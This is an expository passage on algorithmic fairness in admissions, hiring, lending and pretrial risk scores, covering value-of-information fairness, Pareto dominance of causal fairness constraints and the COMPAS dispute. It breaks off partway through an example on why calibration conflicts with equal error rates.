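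Ashurst and colleagues prove that under a loss function that rewards accurate averages, the best model can be forced to introduce such a gap only if adding the protected attribute to its inputs would lower its expected loss. Supplying the attribute as an input therefore removes the incentive. In the music example, this raises the predicted probability for women who failed the entrance test from 0.10 to 0.14, and the average gap disappears. The probability for women who passed falls slightly, from 0.905 to 0.903, because the test is less accurate for women. The result guarantees fairness only in group averages, so it doesn't ensure that every individual is better off.

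The guarantee is also fragile in hiring, where a prediction usually leads to a yes-or-no decision. If the music school admitted everyone with a predicted probability above one half, it would admit exactly those who passed the entrance test, and a 5-point gap would return. Admitting each applicant with a probability equal to their prediction would preserve equal averages, but few schools or employers would accept such a lottery. To see how common the problem might be, for each type of loss function Ashurst and colleagues generated 1,000 random models whose diagrams allowed an introduced gap. A gap of more than one point appeared in 20 per cent of the models when the loss counted only right and wrong answers, and in 16 per cent when it rewarded accurate averages.

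Their measure takes the labels as the standard of comparison, whereas under VoI-fairness the labels are also open to question. By their measure, a model that reproduced the hospital's biased reviews would introduce no unfairness. Ashurst and colleagues recognise this difficulty in an example where human reviewers score job applicants. Degrees in mathematics and statistics are equally valuable and deserve a 5, but the reviewers add a point for men and subtract one for women. A model given only the degree learns to score mathematicians 5.6 and statisticians 4.4, because most mathematicians are men and most statisticians are women. The gap between men and women shrinks from 2 points in the labels to 0.72 in the predictions, so by the overall measure the model has reduced unfairness, even though it now penalises applicants for holding a degree that is popular with women.

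They therefore also compare the effect along each causal path. The path from sex through degree to the score looks legitimate. It has no effect in the reviewers' scores, but it accounts for the whole gap of 0.72 in the model's predictions. A constraint that blocks only the direct path from sex to the score can shift the bias onto the degree in this way. Supplying the applicant's sex as an input would stop the model from penalising statistics degrees, but the model would then reproduce the reviewers' bias in full, giving men a 6 and women a 4. Subtracting the bias from the scores before training, as in the repair of the hospital's reviews, gives everyone a 5.

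## Admission on flawed grades: when the data limit both routes

Even a decision-maker with a sound utility can use only the available information. Jørgensen and colleagues explore how much this matters in several small models, most of them about a college that sees each applicant's grade and group and ought to admit able students. The essential feature is ability, A, which has a mean of 0 and, except where noted, a standard deviation of 1.

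### Grades shifted against one group

In the simplest model, two equally large groups, S = 1 and S = −1, have the same distribution of ability, but discrimination shifts their grades in opposite directions:

G = A + αS.

The college's utility is the total ability of the students it admits, so it gains from admitting anyone above average. Because this utility depends only on ability, it is VoI-fair without repair.

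Suppose α is 0.5. An applicant with a grade of 0.3 has an ability of 0.8 if she comes from the disadvantaged group and −0.2 if she comes from the favoured one. A college that knows her group can subtract the shift and admit her if G − αS ≥ 0. Since G − αS is her ability, the college admits the more able half of each group. This policy satisfies demographic parity, counterfactual fairness and equalised odds (with ability as the true outcome). A college that maximised ability under any of these constraints would arrive at the same policy.

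If the college doesn't know S, it can't make the correction, and its best policy is to admit everyone with a grade of at least 0. This admits 69 per cent of the favoured group and 31 per cent of the other, and lowers the total ability of the admitted students by 12 per cent. The utility still passes the test, which takes ability as known. Jørgensen and colleagues consider this outcome unacceptable and think no acceptable policy exists without S. They give the same cut-off for every α, but it is best only for shifts of up to one standard deviation. With α = 2, a grade of −1 most likely belongs to a disadvantaged applicant with an ability of 1, and a grade of 1 to a favoured applicant with an ability of −1, so the college should prefer the lower grade.

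A constraint makes matters worse here. Suppose a regulator who knows everyone's group demands equal admission rates, while the college still sees only grades. With α = 0.5, the best compliant policy admits applicants with grades above 1.23 or between −1.23 and 0, and rejects those between 0 and 1.23. Grades just below zero are more common in the disadvantaged group, so admitting applicants with those grades instead of grades just above zero equalises the rates with the least loss of ability. The total ability of the admitted students drops to about a ninth of what a college that knew S could achieve.

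Knowing S is not always enough either. In another variant, discrimination affects only the able members of one group, so a student with an ability of 1 gets a grade of −1, just like a student with an ability of −1. Every grade in this group is equally likely to come from an able student or a weak one, so the college expects an average ability of 0 whomever it picks. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that some VoI-fair policies admit nobody from the group. Their own condition on useless inputs leads to a harsher result. Because knowing S doesn't raise the college's utility, the college may use only the grade, and the best policy based on the grade alone rejects the whole group.

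### Accurate data and a bad aim

Jørgensen and colleagues also describe a college that observes ability perfectly but cares only about group membership. It gains 0.5 for each student it admits from group S = 1 and loses 0.5 for each student it admits from S = 0. The groups are equally large and have the same average ability, but the variance of ability is 2 in S = 0 and 1 in S = 1. Without any constraint, the college would admit everyone from S = 1 and no one from S = 0.

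Now suppose a regulator imposes equalised odds, again with ability as the true outcome. At each level of ability a, the college must admit both groups at the same rate. Admitting everyone at that level pays if more of them come from S = 1 than from S = 0, that is, if

φ(a) > φ(a/√2)/√2,

where φ is the standard normal density. Writing out the densities gives exp(−a²/4) > 1/√2, so a² < 2 ln 2, and a must lie between about −1.18 and 1.18.

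The college therefore admits the middle of the range and rejects both ends, including the most able 12 per cent of the favoured group and the most able 20 per cent of the other group. This satisfies the constraint exactly, but the college is using ability as a proxy for group, because members of S = 0 are more common at both extremes. It admits 76 per cent of the favoured group and 59 per cent of the other, and gains about a sixth of what it would have gained from open discrimination.

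Changing the utility can fail in the same way if the designer follows the recipe mechanically. S has value of information once ability is known, so the original utility fails the test. Among utilities that value equally able people equally, the closest to the original assigns each admitted student a value equal to the probability that someone of that ability belongs to S = 1, minus one half. This utility depends only on ability, so it is VoI-fair, but maximising it produces the same policy as equalised odds. The designer has to replace the aim itself, as Jørgensen and colleagues recommend when the original utility is objectionable. A college that valued ability would admit able applicants from both groups, and equalised odds would hold without a regulator.

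### Grades that are noisier for one group

In the hardest of the models, the college's utility is sound and grades are unbiased on average. Both groups have the same distribution of ability, but grades measure it less precisely in one of them, perhaps because the college knows little about the schools its members attended. The random error in the grade has a variance of 1 in the well-measured group, which makes up 99 per cent of applicants, and 2 in the other. The college's utility is A − 1 for each student it admits, where A is the student's ability, so it wants students whose ability is at least one standard deviation above average. About 16 per cent of each group meet that standard.

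A very high grade is partly luck, so the best estimate of an applicant's ability lies somewhere between the grade and the average. The noisier the grade, the closer the estimate is to the average. With normal distributions, the expected ability is G divided by one plus the error variance, which is G/2 in the well-measured group and G/3 in the other. The college wants an expected ability of at least 1, so the cut-offs are 2 and 3. Grades have a variance of 2 in the well-measured group and 3 in the other, so the admission rates are

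1 − Φ(2/√2) = 7.9 per cent and 1 − Φ(3/√3) = 4.2 per cent,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. An applicant with an ability of 2 has a 50 per cent chance of admission in one group and 24 per cent in the other.

This effect is familiar from the economic theory of statistical discrimination, which *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) traces to Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow. In *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access*, Garg, Li and Monachou (2020) extend Phelps's model to applications with several parts, such as grades, essays and test scores. They prove that a college that knows how each part errs for each group can correct for a shift in the average but not for noise. The noisier group is under-represented if the college admits fewer than half of its applicants. With a low standard the effect reverses,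 because the noisier group's estimates are closer to the average and more of them meet the standard. A college that wanted everyone with an ability above −1 would admit 96 per cent of the noisier group and 92 per cent of the other.

Ignoring group membership reverses the gap too. Noise produces more very high grades as well as more very low ones, so with a cut-off of 2 for everyone, the college would admit 12.4 per cent of the group with noisier grades and 7.9 per cent of the other. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) also reports that selection that ignores groups can under-represent the group with less variable estimates.

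The table compares the best policy with what each constraint would require, with the well-measured group listed first. The last column uses what Jørgensen and colleagues call undesert, which is the amount by which admitted students fall below the standard and rejected applicants exceed it, averaged over the whole group.

| Policy | Cut-offs | Admitted | Admitted at ability 2 | Undesert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
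| Best policy | 2 and 3 | 7.9% and 4.2% | 50% and 24% | 0.058 and 0.074 |
| Same cut-off for all | 2 and 2 | 7.9% and 12.4% | 50% and 50% | 0.058 and 0.089 |
| Demographic parity | 2.00 and 2.45 | 7.8% and 7.8% | 50% and 37% | 0.058 and 0.077 |
| Equalised odds, by adding noise | 3 and 3 | 4.2% and 4.2% | 24% and 24% | 0.074 and 0.074 |
| Counterfactual fairness | admit nobody | 0% and 0% | 0% and 0% | 0.083 and 0.083 |

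A college with perfect information would admit equal shares of both groups, so demographic parity looks natural here. With imperfect information, parity requires the college to reject applicants who probably meet the standard, admit applicants who probably don't, or both. Because the noisier group is so small, the college adjusts almost entirely by lowering that group's cut-off. Jørgensen and colleagues object that this becomes absurd as the noise grows. If the error variance were 99, even the 8 per cent of the group who look strongest would have an average ability below 0.2. The objection is weaker with the milder noise in the table, where undesert rises only from 0.074 to 0.077 and a highly able applicant's chance of admission rises from 24 to 37 per cent. Undesert also gives equal weight to undeserved places and undeserved rejections, and applicants may not agree that the two are equally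 bad.

Equalised odds requires both groups to have the same chance of admission at every level of ability. That chance rises more steeply with ability in the group whose grades are more precise, and moving a cut-off shifts the curve without changing its slope. If the college may use only cut-offs, it can therefore satisfy equalised odds only by admitting everybody or nobody. Since the average applicant is worth −1, it admits nobody.

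The college can do better by adding random noise with a variance of 1 to the well-measured group's grades. Grades are then equally unreliable for everyone, the cut-off is 3 for both groups, and equalised odds holds. There is no better way to comply, because matching the other group's chances at every level of ability means treating the well-measured group exactly as if its grades contained the extra noise.

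Counterfactual fairness is stricter still. By a theorem of Nilforoshan and colleagues, it forces the college to ignore grades, and the best policy is again to admit nobody. Jørgensen and colleagues say that such a rule might encourage the college to collect better data but doesn't seriously answer the question of whom to admit with the data it has.

### The objection to levelling down

Adding noise makes the well-measured group worse off and nobody better off, which philosophers call levelling down. Jørgensen and colleagues cite Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, who criticise research on fair machine learning for adopting strict equality by default, which permits levelling down. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) illustrates the objection with a case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Ten people each need five units of medicine to survive,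 and only forty units exist. All ten would die if they each received four units, but giving five units each to eight of them could save those eight.

Colleges are unlikely to blur applicants' grades on purpose, but an organisation can level down without intending to. After settling a discrimination case, Meta introduced a system to reduce differences between groups in who sees certain advertisements. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the system reduced the differences the settlement measured but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw advertisements for opportunities. The settlement's metrics did not require the total number of views to stay the same.

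The objection applies to equality as a target, but not to some other targets. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) compares an egalitarian criterion with one inspired by John Rawls, who judged institutions by how well the worst-off fare. Giving the egalitarian criterion more weight can reduce the number of people accepted from the advantaged group, whereas more weight on the Rawlsian criterion never lowers any group's acceptance rate.

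Hertweck and colleagues suggest distinguishing an ideal of justice, which determines what each individual should receive, from fairness between groups, which concerns how deviations from that ideal are distributed, since no real system achieves it. The college's ideal is to admit exactly those who meet the standard, and undesert measures the deviations. If fairness requires equal undesert across groups, it would justify adding noise. If it instead requires making undesert as small as possible for the group that suffers most, it would justify the cut-offs of 2 and 3, because they already minimise undesert in each group separately. On this second reading, the best policy is fair even though one group still suffers more from mistakes than the other.

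The college could also guarantee able applicants from every group a minimum chance of admission. To give everyone with an ability of 2 a 50% chance, it would have to lower the noisier group's cut-off to 2. The students it admitted from that group would then average 0.95 in ability, slightly below the standard. This guarantee avoids levelling down, but the college still can't tell which of the extra applicants are able.

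### When only hair length is known

The job that requires strength is an extreme case of missing information, because the employer knows only the length of each applicant's hair. Strength and hair length each equal group membership, S, plus independent noise, so within a group, hair length is unrelated to strength. Under the VoI-fair policy, strong and weak applicants from the same group therefore have the same chance of being hired, which is 84 per cent in one group and 16 per cent in the other.

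If the employer could test strength directly and hired everyone above average, the hiring rates would be identical, but everyone hired would be strong. A regulator who looked only at the rates couldn't tell the two policies apart.

Demographic parity would make hair length useless to the employer, because if it hires equal shares of both groups, the people it hires are no stronger on average than people chosen at random. Equalised odds has the same effect, because within each group the decision is already unrelated to strength. Telling the employer each applicant's group, which solved the problem of shifted grades, makes things worse here, because the VoI-fair policy would then be to hire all of one group and none of the other.

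Jørgensen and colleagues find none of the available policies fair, and they are not sure that hiring by hair length is worse than ignoring it. Their intuition seems right if the employer must decide today, but if the employer can wait a week, the obvious answer is to test applicants' strength.

### When better data is the remedy

When the inputs are poor, maximising a VoI-fair utility keeps the expected mistakes in each group as small as the data allow, if the decision-maker may use S, but it doesn't make them equal. A constraint can guarantee some form of equality, but sometimes only by making decisions worse. If neither result is acceptable, Jørgensen and colleagues recommend collecting better data, which for noisy grades means measuring the noisier group more precisely. Better data would not help the college that cared only about group membership, because it already knew everything relevant.

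Lenders face noisy measurements on a large scale. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit reports of 50 million American consumers to property and mortgage records. By a standard measure of how well a score separates defaulters from non-defaulters, a widely used credit score performed about 7 per cent worse for minority mortgage applicants than for others, and about 9 per cent worse for low-income applicants than for higher-income ones. In their model of the mortgage market, the random error in the score had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others.

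Neither training a separate model for each group nor giving disadvantaged groups more weight in training did much to reduce the gap in predictive power between groups. Differences in the content of credit reports, such as records of only a few loans or a few years, explained about half of that gap. Blattner and Nelson estimate that making scores equally precise across groups would cut the disparities in approval rates by about half. The estimate depends on their model of how lenders decide, but the failure of retraining is direct evidence that changing the objective or algorithm would not be enough. The shortage of data can also perpetuate itself, because people who can't get loans don't build up the records that would help them get loans later.

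Collecting more data can exclude people. Suppose the college with noisy grades also required a test that measured ability equally well in both groups, with an error variance of 1. Admission rates would rise from 7.9 to 11.0 per cent in the well-measured group and from 4.2 to 9.8 per cent in the group with noisier grades, narrowing the gap from 3.7 to 1.2 percentage points. But applicants without access to the test couldn't apply. If fewer than about 42 per cent of the group with noisier grades had access, the college would admit fewer people from that group than it did without the test.

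Garg and colleagues prove a similar result for a college with a fixed number of places. Dropping the test increases the disadvantaged group's share of admissions only if that group's access to the test is below a threshold that depends on how informative the rest of the application is. They cite Hyman's finding that for every ten poor students who score well enough for college on the SAT or ACT, the main American admission tests, another five would score that well but take neither test. In the example above, if two thirds of the noisier group could take the test, the college would admit 6.6 per cent of the whole group, more than it admitted without the test, but the remaining third would have no chance. In simulations based on records from the University of Texas at Austin, Garg and colleagues found realistic conditions under which dropping the test improved both the ability of the admitted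 students and fairness between groups, and others under which it worsened both.

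## Admitting a class: what constraints cost in graduates and diversity

A college with a fixed number of places must choose what kind of class to admit. Some members of its admissions committee may care mainly about how many students graduate, and others about how many come from a group under-represented in higher education. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) found that imposing a fairness constraint on such a college usually leaves everyone on the committee worse off by their own standards, because the college could otherwise have admitted a more diverse class in which more students graduated.

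### A simulated college

The simulated college receives 100,000 applications, has places for half of them, and sees only each applicant's race and test score. A third of the applicants belong to a target group whose members have had fewer educational opportunities on average. Those opportunities affect how well prepared an applicant is for college. They also affect the test score, both through preparation and in other ways, such as access to coaching. In the simulation, half of the target group would graduate if admitted, compared with about 68 per cent of the other applicants.

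To a committee member, admitting an applicant who would graduate with probability r is worth

- r + λ, if the applicant belongs to the target group;
- r, if not.

The weight λ is zero for someone who cares only about graduation and larger for someone who also values diversity. Nilforoshan and colleagues found the best policy under each constraint using λ = 1/4, so four more students from the target group counted as much as one more graduate.

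Committee members' utilities are called consistent if the members agree on which applicants would be worth admitting if places were unlimited, and rank the applicants within each group in the same order. The members can then disagree only about how to compare applicants from different groups.

This agreement greatly narrows the choice of policy. If the college rejected one applicant and admitted a weaker one from the same group, swapping the two would raise the expected number of graduates without changing the number of students from each group, so the whole committee would approve. A policy that leaves no such swaps sets one cut-off for each group. The cut-offs may differ, and the more a member values diversity, the lower the cut-off they will want for the target group.

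### What equalised odds costs

A smaller example shows how a constraint can conflict with these cut-offs. Suppose 200 people from group A and 200 from group B, the target group, apply for 200 places. Half of each group have strong test scores and half have weak ones, but the test predicts graduation better in group A.

| | Strong score | Weak score |
|---|---|---|
| Group A: probability of graduating | 0.9 | 0.1 |
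| Group B: probability of graduating | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The college never finds out whether the applicants it rejects would have graduated. Nilforoshan and colleagues therefore use what they call counterfactual equalised odds, which is based on the outcome each applicant would have if admitted. The college must admit applicants who would graduate at the same rate in both groups, and must also admit those who would drop out at the same rate in both groups.

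The college gets the most graduates by admitting everyone with a strong score. But this policy admits 90 of the 100 would-be graduates in group A and only 70 of the 100 in group B, which breaks the constraint. With 200 places, the best way to comply is to make admissions in group A less accurate by rejecting 25 strong applicants and admitting 25 weak ones, all chosen by lot. The college then admits 70 per cent of would-be graduates and 30 per cent of would-be dropouts in each group.

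| Policy | Admitted from A (strong, weak) | Admitted from B (strong, weak) | Expected graduates | Students from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most graduates | 100, 0 | 100, 0 | 160 | 100 |
| Equalised odds | 75, 25 | 100, 0 | 140 | 100 |
| More diverse alternative | 90, 0 | 100, 10 | 154 | 110 |
| Lottery | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 100 | 100 |

Equalised odds reduces the number of graduates by 20 and gives group B no additional places. The more diverse alternative produces 14 more graduates than equalised odds and admits 10 more students from group B, so every committee member prefers it, whatever their λ. Nilforoshan and colleagues call a policy strongly Pareto dominated when, as here, every stakeholder prefers the same feasible alternative.

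### The utility behind the constraint

The multiplier method from the loan example gives the utility that the equalised-odds policy maximises. For a committee member with λ = 0 who values a place at half a graduate, admitting an applicant has a net value of r − 0.5. (Any value for a place between 0.3 and 0.7 leads to the same policy.) The constraint on would-be graduates changes this net value by an amount proportional to r, and the constraint on would-be dropouts by an amount proportional to 1 − r, so within each group the adjusted value is a linear function of r.

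In group A, the college draws lots among the strong applicants and also among the weak ones. It would do so only if it were indifferent about both, so the adjusted value must be zero at r = 0.9 and at r = 0.1. A linear function that is zero at two points is zero everywhere. The multipliers that achieve this also determine the values in group B:

- 0, for every applicant from group A;
- 2r − 1, for an applicant from group B.

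Under equalised odds, the college behaves as if graduation did not matter for students from group A and mattered twice as much for those from group B. A committee would be unlikely to choose this utility openly.

The college also could not use this utility in place of the constraint. The bank in the loan example was indifferent about a single applicant, but the college would be indifferent about every applicant in group A. It could admit only the weak applicants from that group and still maximise the modified utility. The same problem arises in any population where the college has to draw lots among applicants from one group who have different chances of graduating.

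### The dominance theorem

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that this conflict is typical. For almost every population of applicants, and for any consistent set of utilities, every policy that satisfies counterfactual equalised odds is strongly Pareto dominated. The same is true of path-specific fairness, which includes counterfactual fairness, and of conditional principal fairness. Conditional principal fairness requires equal admission rates among applicants who share certain chosen characteristics and would have the same outcomes as each other, both if admitted and if rejected. For example, these might be applicants who would graduate if admitted but would not get a degree if rejected.

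The proof starts from the fact that an efficient policy has one cut-off per group. With two groups, the college has two numbers to choose. It has to fill its places, equalise the admission rates of would-be graduates and equalise those of would-be dropouts, which makes three equations. In outline, the argument for counterfactual equalised odds has three steps:

1. Once the college has set a cut-off for group A, equal rates among would-be graduates determine the cut-off for group B. The number of places then determines both. At most one efficient policy can therefore satisfy the constraint.
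2. Now change the population slightly by moving some would-be dropouts from one side of a cut-off to the other, without touching the would-be graduates. The same pair of cut-offs is still the only candidate, but the admission rates of would-be dropouts no longer match, except by coincidence.
3. These coincidences are so rare that, taken over all possible populations, they make up a negligible set.

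"Almost every" has a technical meaning here. If there were only finitely many types of applicant, a population would be a list of proportions that add up to one, and the exceptions would have zero volume among all such lists, just as a single point has zero area. Nilforoshan and colleagues use an extension of this idea to infinitely many types. They also assume that the values of applicants vary continuously. When many applicants are tied, the college has more freedom to choose among them, and some exceptions can survive small changes in the population.

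An exception to the theorem can matter even if it has zero volume. If the two groups had identical distributions of scores and graduation, which a society might reasonably aim for, one cut-off for everybody would satisfy equalised odds without any loss. The theorem also doesn't show how large the loss from a constraint is. Suppose the probabilities in group B were 0.89 and 0.11 instead of 0.7 and 0.3. Equalised odds would still be dominated, but the college would lose only one graduate out of 179. The most productive policy would miss the constraint by one percentage point, which many regulators would tolerate. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that the spirit of the criticism extends to approximate constraints, but the loss depends on how loose the constraint is and how much the groups differ.

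The assumption of consistent utilities is restrictive because real admissions committees disagree about applicants within a group as well as between groups. One member may prefer the applicant with the better test score, and another the applicant who worked evenings to support a family. Swapping one for the other then makes the class worse in one member's view, so fewer policies are dominated.

### Constraints that can escape

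Demographic parity adds only one equation to the one that fixes the number of places, so two cut-offs, one for each group, can satisfy both. In the simulated college, admitting the top-scoring half of each group achieves parity. If the target group gets more places this way than under the policy with the most graduates, no other policy has both more graduates and more students from that group.

Counterfactual predictive parity also adds just one equation. It requires that, among rejected applicants, the same share of each group would have graduated if admitted. Nilforoshan and colleagues show that an efficient policy can satisfy this in general, but not in a common case, where the target group has a lower average graduation rate and both groups' probabilities of graduating follow beta distributions (flexible curves between 0 and 1) with the same spread parameter. If both groups faced the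 same cut-off, the target group's rejected applicants would on average be less likely to graduate than the other group's. To equalise these rates, the college has to reject stronger applicants from the target group and admit weaker ones from the other group. It ends up with fewer graduates and a less diverse class than it would without the constraint.

The conflict arises even when people are not competing for places. In the 2023 version of their review, Corbett-Davies and Goel consider screening for diabetes, where doctors could test everybody if that were worthwhile. If doctors tested people with a risk of at least 1.5 per cent, as a study they cite recommends, they would test 81 per cent of Asian Americans and 69 per cent of White Americans. Thresholds of 2.2 per cent for Asian Americans and 1 per cent for White Americans would bring both rates to 75 per cent. Some Asian Americans would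 then miss a test they should have, and some White Americans would have one they do not need. Because tests are not scarce, as places at the college are, nobody benefits from these mistakes.

### How a constraint can force a lottery

Counterfactual fairness has the most extreme effect. Under this constraint, an applicant's chance of admission must equal the average chance the same person would have had as a member of the other group. Suppose test scores are high, middle or low, and race affects them through schooling, more for some people than for others. Let p be the highest chance of admission the college gives anyone, and suppose members of group B with high scores get it.

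1. If these applicants had belonged to group A, suppose that 60 per cent of them would have had high scores, 30 per cent middle scores and 10 per cent low scores. The constraint requires p = 0.6a + 0.3b + 0.1c, where a, b and c are the chances that the college gives to members of group A with high, middle and low scores.
2. None of these three chances can exceed p, so their average can equal p only if all three do. Every member of group A therefore has the same chance, p.
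3. Now take any other member of group B, such as someone with a low score. As a member of group A, this person would have had a chance of p whatever their score, so the constraint requires the college to give them p as well.

Everyone has the same chance of admission, so a college with places for half of its applicants has to decide each admission by tossing a coin. The exact percentages don't matter as long as none is zero. In the small college, the lottery produces 100 graduates, compared with 160 under the best policy, and admits no more students from group B.

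For path-specific fairness, the result depends on which causal routes count as unfair. If they include both the direct use of race and its effect on test scores, the argument is unchanged. In their simulation, Nilforoshan and colleagues count only the route through education to the test score, and they report the same lottery. But by their definition, the comparison then changes the applicant's score and not the race that the college sees. The argument then shows only that chances must be equal within each group, so the college could run separate lotteries with different odds. These would still be dominated, because the college could keep the number of places for each group the same and fill them with that group's best-scoring applicants.

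Adding an input that race does not affect makes the lottery less uniform but no more sensible. In an example from Nilforoshan and colleagues, race has no influence on age, so the college may treat older and younger applicants differently, but it must still ignore test scores.

The argument fails if each applicant has only one possible counterfactual score. Suppose belonging to group B lowered everyone's score by exactly 5 points. With cut-offs of 70 for group A and 65 for group B, each applicant would get the same decision as a member of either group, so the college would satisfy the constraint without a lottery. The hospital's repaired hiring policy satisfied path-specific fairness for the same reason. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such constant shifts to be rare, because race probably affects people's scores differently. Their dominance theorem excludes this case by assuming that actual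 values do not exactly determine counterfactual ones.

Some versions of path-specific fairness compare averages over broad categories of applicants instead of people with the same race and score. These versions don't necessarily lead to a lottery, but the dominance theorem usually still applies to them.

### Constraints as rights

These results count against a constraint if fairness is an aim to be weighed against graduation and diversity. Someone might reply that applicants have a right to be treated in a certain way, and that the college may pursue its aims only in ways that respect this right. The philosopher Robert Nozick called such limits side constraints. Equal votes are an example. A country might get better governments by giving well-informed citizens extra votes, but few people would accept that as a reason to do it. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that even very limited individual rights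 can conflict with the principle that a society should choose whatever everyone prefers.

This reply is consistent with the theorem. If one committee member ruled out every policy that broke the constraint, the best policy that satisfied it would no longer be dominated. Respecting the right would then mean 20 fewer graduates in the small college, and the committee could still ask whether the right was worth that loss.

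The stakeholders in the theorem also do not include the applicants. The dominating policy is better for everyone who judges the class as a whole, but it can be worse for some applicants. If the small college abandoned equalised odds for the more diverse alternative, it would produce more graduates, but 25 weak applicants from group A would lose their places. Similarly, replacing a lottery with cut-offs would deny people with poor scores a chance of admission.

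The reply is most convincing for a rule against using race at all, because an individual can complain that the college broke it, and the law often recognises such a complaint. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that in *SFFA v. Harvard* (2023) the US Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions, but allowed them to consider an applicant's account of how race had affected their life. In the theorem, a policy is feasible if it admits no more applicants than there are places, so the dominating alternatives may include separate cut-offs by race, which an American college could not lawfully use. Corbett-Davies and Goel also accept that the legal, political and social benefits of ignoring race or sex may sometimes outweigh the loss of accuracy.

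The case for a right to equalised odds is weaker. Equalised odds is a relation between group averages, so applicants cannot tell from their own treatment whether the college has met it. In the small college, the same 100 members of group B get in with or without the constraint. It harms the strong applicants from group A who lose their places to weaker ones, and they seem to have the better complaint.

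Counterfactual fairness is harder to judge. An applicant who went to a worse school because of her race has a real grievance, and a lottery stops her race from affecting her chances. But it does so by making everything else irrelevant too, including what she achieved despite her school.

### Deriving the weight on diversity

Nilforoshan and colleagues recommend including the preference for diversity in the utility function and maximising that function without a fairness constraint. This leaves open how large λ, the weight on diversity, should be. A college could ask the people concerned what weight they would choose. Jørgensen and colleagues instead try to derive it from the value of information.

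They simulate a mathematics department with 100,000 applicants and places for half of them. About a third of the applicants belong to a disadvantaged minority. The department sees each applicant's group, mathematics test score and résumé score, and wants as many graduates as possible. Minority applicants have slightly lower test scores on average and much lower résumé scores. About 30 per cent of all applicants would graduate if admitted.

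Minority applicants are less likely to graduate than majority applicants with the same test score, partly because their résumés tend to be weaker. If the department knew only the test scores, it would therefore also want to know each applicant's group, and it would use that to set a higher cut-off for the minority. Jørgensen and colleagues find this incentive unfair, so they treat the test score as the essential feature and look for a utility that removes the incentive.

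They subtract a fixed amount for each majority student admitted. Group membership has no value only if the department wants the same test cut-off for both groups, so the amount must equal the difference between the groups' graduation probabilities at that cut-off, which is about 7 percentage points. They estimate it at 0.070 using simulated records of a policy that admits everybody. A real department would not have such records.

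The department then selects students using all three inputs, once with the original utility and once with the modified one.

| | Original utility | With the offset of 0.070 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 25,670 | 25,573 | −97 |
| Minority students admitted | 11,057 | 13,114 | +2,057 |
| Minority graduates | 5,067 | 5,461 | +394 |

About 2,000 places move from the majority to the minority. The total number of graduates falls only slightly, because 19 per cent of the minority students who gain a place graduate, compared with 24 per cent of the majority students they replace. In 100 repetitions of the simulation, the department on average admitted 2,089 more minority students, of whom 426 graduated, and had 76 fewer graduates overall, which is fewer than four for every hundred places transferred.

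The offset, 0.07, plays the same role as λ in Nilforoshan and colleagues' utility. The resulting policy admits applicants whose predicted probability of graduating is above their group's cut-off, and no alternative produces both more graduates and more minority students. If the groups were racial, the American ban on considering race would also apply to this policy.

The size and direction of the offset depend on which feature is essential. If graduation is essential, the original utility already passes the test because it depends only on graduation, so the department needs no offset. Jørgensen and colleagues reject this choice because it would let the department set a higher test cut-off for the minority whenever résumés were unavailable.

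In the simulation, however, the department also sees résumés, which reverse the comparison. Among applicants with equal test and résumé scores, those from the minority are more likely to graduate, so the original utility already favours them. The offset corrects an incentive that would matter only if the department lacked the résumés. If both scores were essential features, the original utility would fail the fairness test because it favours the minority, and the correction would have to favour the majority. The department would then admit fewer minority students than before the correction.

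Jørgensen and colleagues present their method as a principled alternative to choosing λ arbitrarily. The method does determine the offset once the department has named the essential feature, but the offset also depends on the number of places. If the department admitted only a tenth of its applicants, the simulation's equations would give a difference of about 9 percentage points at the test cut-off instead of 7. A department that became more selective would therefore have to raise the offset, even if nobody's views about diversity had changed.

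## Pretrial risk scores: the COMPAS data

The best-known dispute about fair predictions concerns defendants awaiting trial in Broward County, Florida. Judges deciding whom to release could consult COMPAS, a commercial risk score made by Northpointe. According to the news organisation ProPublica, the scores come from 137 questions, some answered by defendants and the rest from criminal records. Race is not an input, and Northpointe does not publish how it calculates the scores. Each defendant receives a score from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 counted as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

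### What ProPublica and Northpointe found

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) compares scores from 2013 and 2014 with arrests over the next two years. The table covers 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants and combines medium and high scores as "higher risk".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher risk, among those with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
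| Labelled low risk, among those with a new arrest (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |
| New arrest, among those labelled low risk | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica concluded from the error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Black defendants' longer criminal records explain only part of the gap in these rates. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found that among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After adjustment for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

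Northpointe replied that a higher-risk label meant much the same for both groups, since 63 per cent of Black and 59 per cent of white defendants who received it were arrested again. The rates were even closer at individual scores. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) found that 61 per cent of Black and 60 per cent of white defendants with a score of seven were arrested again.

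ProPublica's data overstate the overall re-arrest rate because they leave out people with less than two years of follow-up if they had no new arrest, but include them if they had one. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects this error, which lowers the rate from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent. The correction changes the predictive values Northpointe relied on, but hardly changes the error rates ProPublica cited.

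### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 people, and a tool estimates each person's risk as either 20 or 60 per cent. These figures are correct in both groups, but more people in group B have the high score.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 60%: new arrest, no new arrest | 15, 10 | 45, 30 |
| Score of 20%: new arrest, no new arrest | 15, 60 | 5, 20 |
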